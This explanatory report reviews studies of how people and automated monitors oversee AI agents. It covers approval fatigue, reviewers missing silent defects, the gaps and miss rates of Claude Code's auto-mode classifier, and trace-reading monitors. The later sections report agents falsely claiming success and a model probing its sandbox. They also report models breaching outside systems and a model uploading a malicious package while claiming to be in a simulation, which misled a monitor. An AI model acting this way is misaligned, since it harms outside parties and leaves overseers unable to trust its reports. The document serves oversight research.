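2. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and an agent gives them fewer occasions to do it.
3. Extended use of agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them.
4. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve anything that sounds fluent, later agents may learn to write explanations that are easy to approve without thinking.

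The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on automation has long supported the first two. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' own accounts. Anthropic's test does not show lasting harm, because a tester who approves everything by late afternoon may be alert again the next morning. To show it, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential feedback loop, not an observed one.

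Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorize actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

There are some signs that users adapt, though. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, newer users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. They may have learned which moments deserve attention, or they may have more to interrupt because they let the agent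 run for longer.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but an explanation helps only someone with enough attention left to read it critically, and no display can fix an exhausting work schedule. The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on progress nobody has demonstrated, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them.

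Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the overseer's working conditions as well as to the software. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. A missed error could trigger a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to evaluate staff. They do not test whether any of these measures improves oversight of agents.

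### Fewer prompts

If people become less careful with every prompt, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. But an agent that pauses less often can also take a mistake further before anyone sees it. When mistakes are reversible, a simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, each of the agent's steps takes *t* seconds, and each step has a probability *p* of going wrong. If the owner checks every *k* steps, checking costs *c ÷ k* seconds per step. A mistake goes unnoticed for about *k ÷ 2* steps on average, and redoing them costs *p × t × k ÷ 2* seconds per step. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

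*k = √(2c ÷ (p × t))*

With 30-second checks, 10-second steps and a 2% chance of error per step, the owner should check about every 17 steps. The model optimistically assumes that checks always catch mistakes. It also doesn't apply to refunds and emails, which need a check beforehand because the agent can't undo them by going back a few steps.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested two ways of reducing prompts with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

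People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, which included all seven. This group blocked 53.9%, so removing nearly half of the prompts did not improve the blocking rate.

The remaining participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive ones.

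These results count against the idea that fewer prompts are enough by themselves, but they don't rule out a benefit in longer sessions, because eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed the call even though nobody had asked for it.

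### Approving plans instead of steps

People can also approve a plan before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People engage more with plans, but they may reject one because they want the work done differently rather than because they spotted a danger.

In a more direct test, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. Forty-eight participants supervised agents on live websites. The study separated how often the agent took a problematic action from how often people successfully intervened once they could see it. A simple count of failures would combine these two outcomes.

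Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at correcting those that still occurred. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' opinions.

The distinction matters because preventing harmful attempts can make up for stopping few of them. Suppose the shop's agent attempts something harmful in 20 of 100 runs and the owner stops a quarter of the attempts, so 15 get through. If reviewing plans cuts the attempts to eight and the owner still stops a quarter, six get through. If the agent still made 20 attempts, the owner would have to stop 14 of them, or 70%, to get the same result. Nothing in Anthropic's test suggests that people could stop that many by approving commands.

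A plan covers only what the agent intends at the start. Agents often skip planned steps, as the SWE-chat sessions showed, and a web page or an error message can lead an agent to do something nobody approved. A harness could ask for approval again whenever the agent tries to act outside the plan.

### Marking the moments that need judgment

In Chen and colleagues' interviews and comments, participants' ability to intervene depended partly on recognizing that a risky moment required a decision, not just on having a stop button. Some participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* complained that the agent chose between several acceptable products without consulting them, although it asked them to confirm sensitive actions such as placing an order. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people whose agents had been made to act against them, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and evidence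 that is quick to check.

Hossain and colleagues' prompt is one such design because it states the combined effect of several steps and links to the events behind it. The prompt depends on software to find those effects, and in a separate test their software detected 89% of violations. An overseer who relies on such warnings may pay less attention when none appears.

Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer whether an action is reversible, and letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions so that people can judge them together. The shop's owner could review all 60 refunds in a single list, with the original charge, the correct price and the refund in adjacent columns. A refund of €30 among dozens of €3 refunds would be easy to spot. The email to 200 customers would still get its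 own prompt, with the full text and the list of recipients, and the harness would not send it until the owner had answered.

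## People reviewing the work after a run

Someone who reviews an agent's work after a run has some advantages over a live overseer. The material doesn't change during the review, no prompt is waiting for an answer, and the reviewer can examine the log, the screenshots and the result in any order. Review comes too late to stop a refund or an email, but a team can hold back finished code until someone has checked it.

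The hardest errors to catch at this stage are silent defects, which are errors in finished work that the available checks do not reveal. In two recent experiments, reviewers missed 46% of wrong answers and 61% of silent defects, even though they had the full trace or the complete code.

### Missed errors in web tasks

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. All three used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows a text trace beside the browser. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Many of the final results were still wrong:

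| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a list of every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These are error rates for the person and the agent together. They don't show how many of the agent's mistakes people caught, because a participant who noticed a mistake could correct it before the end.

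The one failure in the pizza task involved a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the trace, but the cart in the browser held only two.

In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of the agent's actions has no entry for a part of the page the agent never read.

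The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

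Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and some investigated further only if it seemed unlikely. That approach can catch an absurd answer, but an answer based on an estimated ticket price is usually plausible.

### Three ways to summarize a run

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and linked each to annotated screenshots:

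- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A **citation** summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- A **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

For the online shop, a flowchart would show the agent opening the price list, editing the table and sending refunds. A specification might include the requirement "every customer who paid the old price since December 1 has a refund" and the assumption "all parcels weigh under two kilograms".

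Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, then judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could also open the original trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
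| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show sensible steps without showing that the agent carried one out badly.

The specification's lead is weak evidence, though, because each kind of summary had its own three tasks and the specification's may have been easier. Participants also spent longer with the specification and opened the original trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some found a checklist separated from the agent's actions hard to follow.

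### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it uncertain. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of the runs.

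Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

*g = (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction*

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.64 with the ordinary trace and 4.82 with the new interface. Dividing the difference of 1.18 points by the two groups' combined standard deviation of about 1.34 gives an effect size of 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

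| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new interface seems to have helped people find errors faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed one. The intervals are wide, and only the one for confidence excludes zero, by a tiny margin. The time and confidence calculations also treat every judgment as independent, although the same 12 people made them all.

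The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy therefore came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks raised people's confidence. The researchers had assigned the marks by following the trace, so if the trace wrongly indicated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist did too. Such a check mark repeats the agent's account in a more convincing form. In the shop, the mark beside "every customer has a refund" would be more reliable if it came from the payment company's records.

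Other new displays, including HANSEL by Zhang and colleagues, have saved time. Eight people took 90 seconds per question about agent runs with *AgentGUI*, compared with 145 with an existing dashboard, and there was no sign that they became less accurate. But finding requested information quickly is different from noticing an error that nobody has pointed out.

### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 programmers, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and visibly failed the supplied checks in the other two. Participants had the complete requirements and code, and could run their own examples or question the agent. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not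 guarantee correct code.

Few reviewers at work have such good access to such a small piece of software. Even so, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they didn't fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of that difference is probably time spent on the repair. Some defects were hard to find even with more time. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task that took 6.1 minutes on average, but only 8% in a scheduling task that took 8.7 minutes.

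In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In the scheduling task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one of 12 participants fixed this error.

The researchers traced how far each review got:

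| Where the review ended | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
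| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

People failed mostly because they didn't work out what to test. They did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 29 of the 43 failures they never examined a risk specific to the task. When a test produced evidence of the defect, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

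### Does a failure make people more careful?

A visible failure may make people check the next piece of work more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The gap is large, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they still call it only suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

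Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized the defect more often (54% of cases, up from 31%).

Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also reported starting to suspect "a trap in the questions", which people have less reason to do in ordinary work. Still, the result gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant known errors in an agent's work, since people rarely find out about the silent defects they miss.

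### Shortcuts in everyday review

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. They typically opened the diff, looked at the main changes and ran tests. They reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that other teams relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

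They described two main difficulties. Code they had not written took longer to understand, and one of them compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting. They also felt they had to review everything again whenever the agent fixed a problem, because the fix might have changed something else.

To cope, the developers took four shortcuts, and the other evidence gives reasons to distrust each of them:

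- **Reading the plan instead of the work.** Agents often skip planned steps, and people in the web studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible.
- **Treating passing tests as proof.** One developer argued that, with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. But every silent defect in the programming experiment passed the supplied tests.
- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over function names, explanations and summaries of changes. An agent's summary usually mentions only a fraction of its actions, and a defect like the one in the scheduling task can come down to a single character.
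- **Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Some gained confidence when two agents agreed, but this is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than people can read. They studied experienced users, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, who mostly gave agents small tasks. People with less experience or longer tasks may rely on shortcuts even more.

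### How often people review agents' code

Public records show that a lot of agent-written code gets no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge changes) that agents wrote for fairly popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%.

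This does not necessarily mean that people neglect agents' code in particular. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's pull requests.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. Contributors may have read the code carefully before submitting it, and reviewers can approve code without reading it, so review records do not prove whether anyone checked the code.

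Reviews also seem to be getting less detailed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines have fallen by roughly half since early 2024. The rate also fell for pull requests with no detectable use of AI, though people still formally reviewed about 80% of those.

### Twice the output without more reverts

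*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that companies can rely on agents without releasing much worse software, even when people miss many errors and review less thoroughly. The study covered 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

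The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly.

A revert rate is a good measure of obvious failures. If a change breaks the login page, someone will probably notice within hours and undo it. The stable rate is therefore evidence against a surge in such failures. It also suggests that either the human reviews the company gave up had not been preventing many of them, or automated review now prevents them instead.

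But a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it:

*revert rate ≈ share of changes with a defect × share of defects noticed × share of noticed defects reverted*

Suppose 10% of changes are defective, people notice 40% of the defective changes, and they revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is 2%. If defective changes then double to 20% while people notice only 20% of them, the revert rate is still 2%.

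Growth in output can also hide a problem. If output doubles in a month but people take several months to discover bad changes, the revert rate will fall at first even if quality is unchanged. Developers at the company did create more reverts than before, about 1.4 times as many each, but their total pull requests grew faster, to 1.8 times. (These figures are estimates of the change within individual developers.)

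Bug fixes grew even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

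Counting reverts misses bugs that developers fixed without a revert. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) includes these bugs by starting from later bug fixes and identifying the changes that introduced each bug. It reports that agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often over time. Better models and more experienced reviewers may explain this, but people have also had less time to find the bugs in recent changes.

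Automated review may have made up for some of the lost human attention at the company. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The test could include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well AI reviewers catch bugs that everyone missed.

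The results from He and colleagues are therefore compatible with the high miss rates in the experiments. A scheduling program that merges back-to-back classes might run for weeks before a customer complains, and a developer would then probably fix the faulty comparison without reverting the whole change.

### What reviewers need besides the record

Listing requirements and assumptions is the most promising way to present a finished run, because it draws attention to choices the agent made without asking. Links to the evidence also save time. But neither helps reviewers much with errors of omission. One participant in the web studies could check individual facts but could not confirm that the agent had searched thoroughly.

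Reviewers who read the record in order also follow the agent's reasoning, so if the agent assumes that every parcel is light, each later step will look consistent with that assumption. The evidence that would expose an error may not exist until the reviewer creates it, as with the charge and matching refund in the billing task.

The shop's owner could therefore check the result before opening the log. The owner would first write down what must be true if the work is correct, then export all orders to Norway since December 1 and compare them with the payment company's completed refunds. The owner would also calculate the correct refund for one light and one heavy parcel to test the agent's choice of price. If something doesn't match, the log can help the owner find out why. None of these studies tested this procedure, but it addresses the most common failure in the programming experiment,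 which was checking the work without deciding what could be wrong with it.

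## Automated monitors that read the record

Software can read every entry in a log and doesn't get tired. A monitor is an automated system that reads some or all of a run's record and can raise an alarm or block an action. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions or failed runs that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or successful runs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging everything.

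Monitors differ most in what they read. Some check one action at a time before it runs, some keep a running score of the agent's behavior, and others use a language model to read the whole trace.

### Checking each action before it runs

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. In a test with planted commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them, while people stopped 13.6%. The classifier is a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026.

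Many actions never reach the classifier. The harness automatically allows tools that only read or search, and it lets the agent edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the online shop, the agent could change the price table without a check, but each refund request would go to the classifier.

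The classifier checks the action against more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization, disabling logs or running code from a stranger's repository. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

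The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all tool results and the agent's prose, including its reasoning.

Anthropic removes the agent's words because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had approved a deletion. It removes the tool results because they can include text from web pages and files in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and the classifier might follow them. The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate program scans each one first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

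Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's words and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, possibly because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

This design lets the classifier see little of the agent's surroundings. If the shop's owner never mentioned order 1048, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that number from the payment company or made it up. It also couldn't recognize that a €30 refund should have been €3, because the original charge and the new price both arrived in tool results, which it doesn't see. The classifier is better suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions than one that follows them incorrectly.

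When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the request as if it came from the user, so everything in it looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handoff and the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent.

### What the classifier missed

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model considers the case again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

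| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

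The 17% miss rate is the better guide to ordinary use of the two because it comes from actions agents really attempted. But it is imprecise. If the classifier missed nine of the 52 actions, the 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later, so the set omits any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

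After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. The harness stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic warns in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little information about the system. Anthropic still recommends running agents in isolated environments.

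### A running score of behavior

An agent can also fail without doing anything that a rule would block. It may click the same checkbox repeatedly, try several approaches that don't work, and then report that it has finished. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) presents an alarm for this kind of failure. The alarm measures how much a run resembles successful ones, rather than checking whether any particular action is allowed.

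CURA was tested on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary Linux desktop. An agent based on the model Qwen3.7-Plus fully completed 290 of 361 tasks, and it never ended a run by reporting that it had failed. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming success, six reached the limit of 100 steps, and one was stopped by a content filter.

The agent often acknowledged problems in its reasoning that it left out of its final report. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles", but still declared the task done. CURA looks for sixteen such patterns, including phrases like "not working" and "different approach". At least one appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were 2.4 times as long and so had more chances to include one.

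During a run, CURA combines six signals:

- how often the agent has recently written about changing its approach;
- how unusual the step is in its duration, the amount of text and the change on screen;
- how much the new screen differs from what a model trained on successful runs predicted;
- how much text the agent has produced;
- how the agent divides its time among the screens it visits;
- how different the current screen is from earlier ones.

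It puts the signals on a common scale and adds them to get a score, *S*, for each step. A high score suggests trouble, but one odd step proves little, so CURA keeps a running sum:

*W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − k)*

Here *W_t* is the accumulated risk after step *t*, starting from zero. The constant *k*, which is 0.5 in CURA, is an allowance for ordinary variation. It comes off the total at every step, so slightly unusual behavior doesn't build up into an alarm. The total can't fall below zero, which prevents a long smooth stretch at the start from hiding trouble later. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 2:

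| Step | Score | Calculation | Accumulated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.7 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.2 |

The alarm sounds at step five. Step four looked normal and lowered the total, but the total still included evidence from steps two and three.

Real thresholds are much higher. Kumar and colleagues set them using only successful runs, so a company could do the same without collecting examples of failure. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it as long as a statistical test gave 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within a chosen limit. With a 10% limit, the threshold was 16.97.

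| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

With the 10% limit, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures and wrongly flagged 19 of the 290 successes. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only while successful runs resemble those used to set the threshold. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning, the false-alarm rate tripled.

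Counting how much text the agent produced identified failures in retrospect nearly as well as CURA's full score, and is much simpler. Given a failed run and a successful run picked at random, CURA ranks the failed one as riskier 82.8% of the time and the text count does so 80.2% of the time, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the final amount of text is known only after the run. When both methods had to raise the alarm during the run with a 10% limit on false alarms, CURA caught 41% of failures and the text count caught 34%. CURA's figure is slightly lower here because it comes from runs that the researchers had not used to set its threshold. With a 5% limit, the text count did slightly better.

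### Failures that look like normal work

CURA caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught only 22% in browser tasks and none in tasks that used a media player or a document editor. Most of the failures it missed were short and uneventful. With a threshold of 16.97, a run that scored 2.0 at every step would set off the alarm only at step 12, and many failed runs end before then.

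A wrong belief may leave no trace in the agent's behavior. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained mistaken assumptions about the required style, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 when given the right content, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. The shop's agent would look just as normal if it charged the light-parcel price for every order.

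An overseer also can't reliably use the alarm to work out what went wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried to use its signals to distinguish failures that a better plan would have fixed from other failures, and did little better than chance.

How an organization responds to the alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. Stopping every flagged run cut the text the agent produced by 28%, but it also lowered the share of fully completed tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some flagged runs would have succeeded. Asking for help worked better. The researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, step in whenever the alarm sounded. The alarm sounded in 38 of the reruns, and 23 tasks succeeded.

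Some of those successes may have been luck, since an agent can fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt. Conversely, of 46 successful runs that the alarm had wrongly flagged, eight failed when the researchers repeated them with the stronger model on call. The number of completed tasks therefore rose by 15 rather than 23, from 290 to 305.

### Reading the whole trace

OpenAI argues that checking single actions is no longer enough when a model works unsupervised for hours or days, because those checks can't reveal the intent of the whole run. In one case, its model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, so that it could upload its work to GitHub. A reviewer who saw only one of those attempts might take it for routine troubleshooting, but would find that explanation less plausible after seeing the full hour.

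A language model can read the whole record and connect the steps. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, models given the record of a coding run identified the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of cases. But models can also accept too many claims, and one accepted 67% of agents' claims where a person accepted 36%. They also need to see enough of the record. In the OSWorld runs, Kumar and colleagues found that a language model judging from a single screenshot predicted failure no better than chance.

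In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the largest published use of this method. The search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January.

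Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to read in the second. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring about incidents that leave such signs in the record, but the first stage would have discarded any that did not.

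### When the agent's explanation misleads the monitor

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. Newer monitors that block actions during a run caught the behavior reliably, though it is easier to build a monitor for an incident that has already happened.

Another group of monitors reads the agent's reasoning after the run, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

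Anthropic made a similar mistake. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the exercise. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. By then it had found that Claude often continued its attack even when researchers edited the record to make the environment look more real.

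In one experiment, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the steps that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely than the original model to recognize signs of a real system. This suggests that a monitor could help by assessing the tool results before it reads the agent's interpretation of them.

Auto mode's classifier doesn't read tool results, because an attacker could use them to manipulate it. Reading less makes a monitor harder to mislead, but also less likely to notice that the agent misunderstood its surroundings. No single choice of inputs removes both risks, which is a reason to run monitors with different inputs.

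OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several such layers in the company's internal system: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numerical activity inside a model as it works. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's classifiers check this activity at every token, before there is a complete tool call to log. A company that uses someone else's model through an API generally can't use such probes, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

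### How many alarms are real

An overseer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. This depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common dangerous actions are:

*share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)*

The table shows what would happen if auto mode's March figures, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, held both where 1 action in 100 is dangerous and where 1 in 10,000 is. Each column contains 100 dangerous actions, so the monitor catches 83 in either setting.

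| | 1 in 100 is dangerous | 1 in 10,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 83 | 83 |
| Harmless actions | 9,900 | 999,900 |
| False alarms (0.4% of harmless actions) | 40 | 4,000 |
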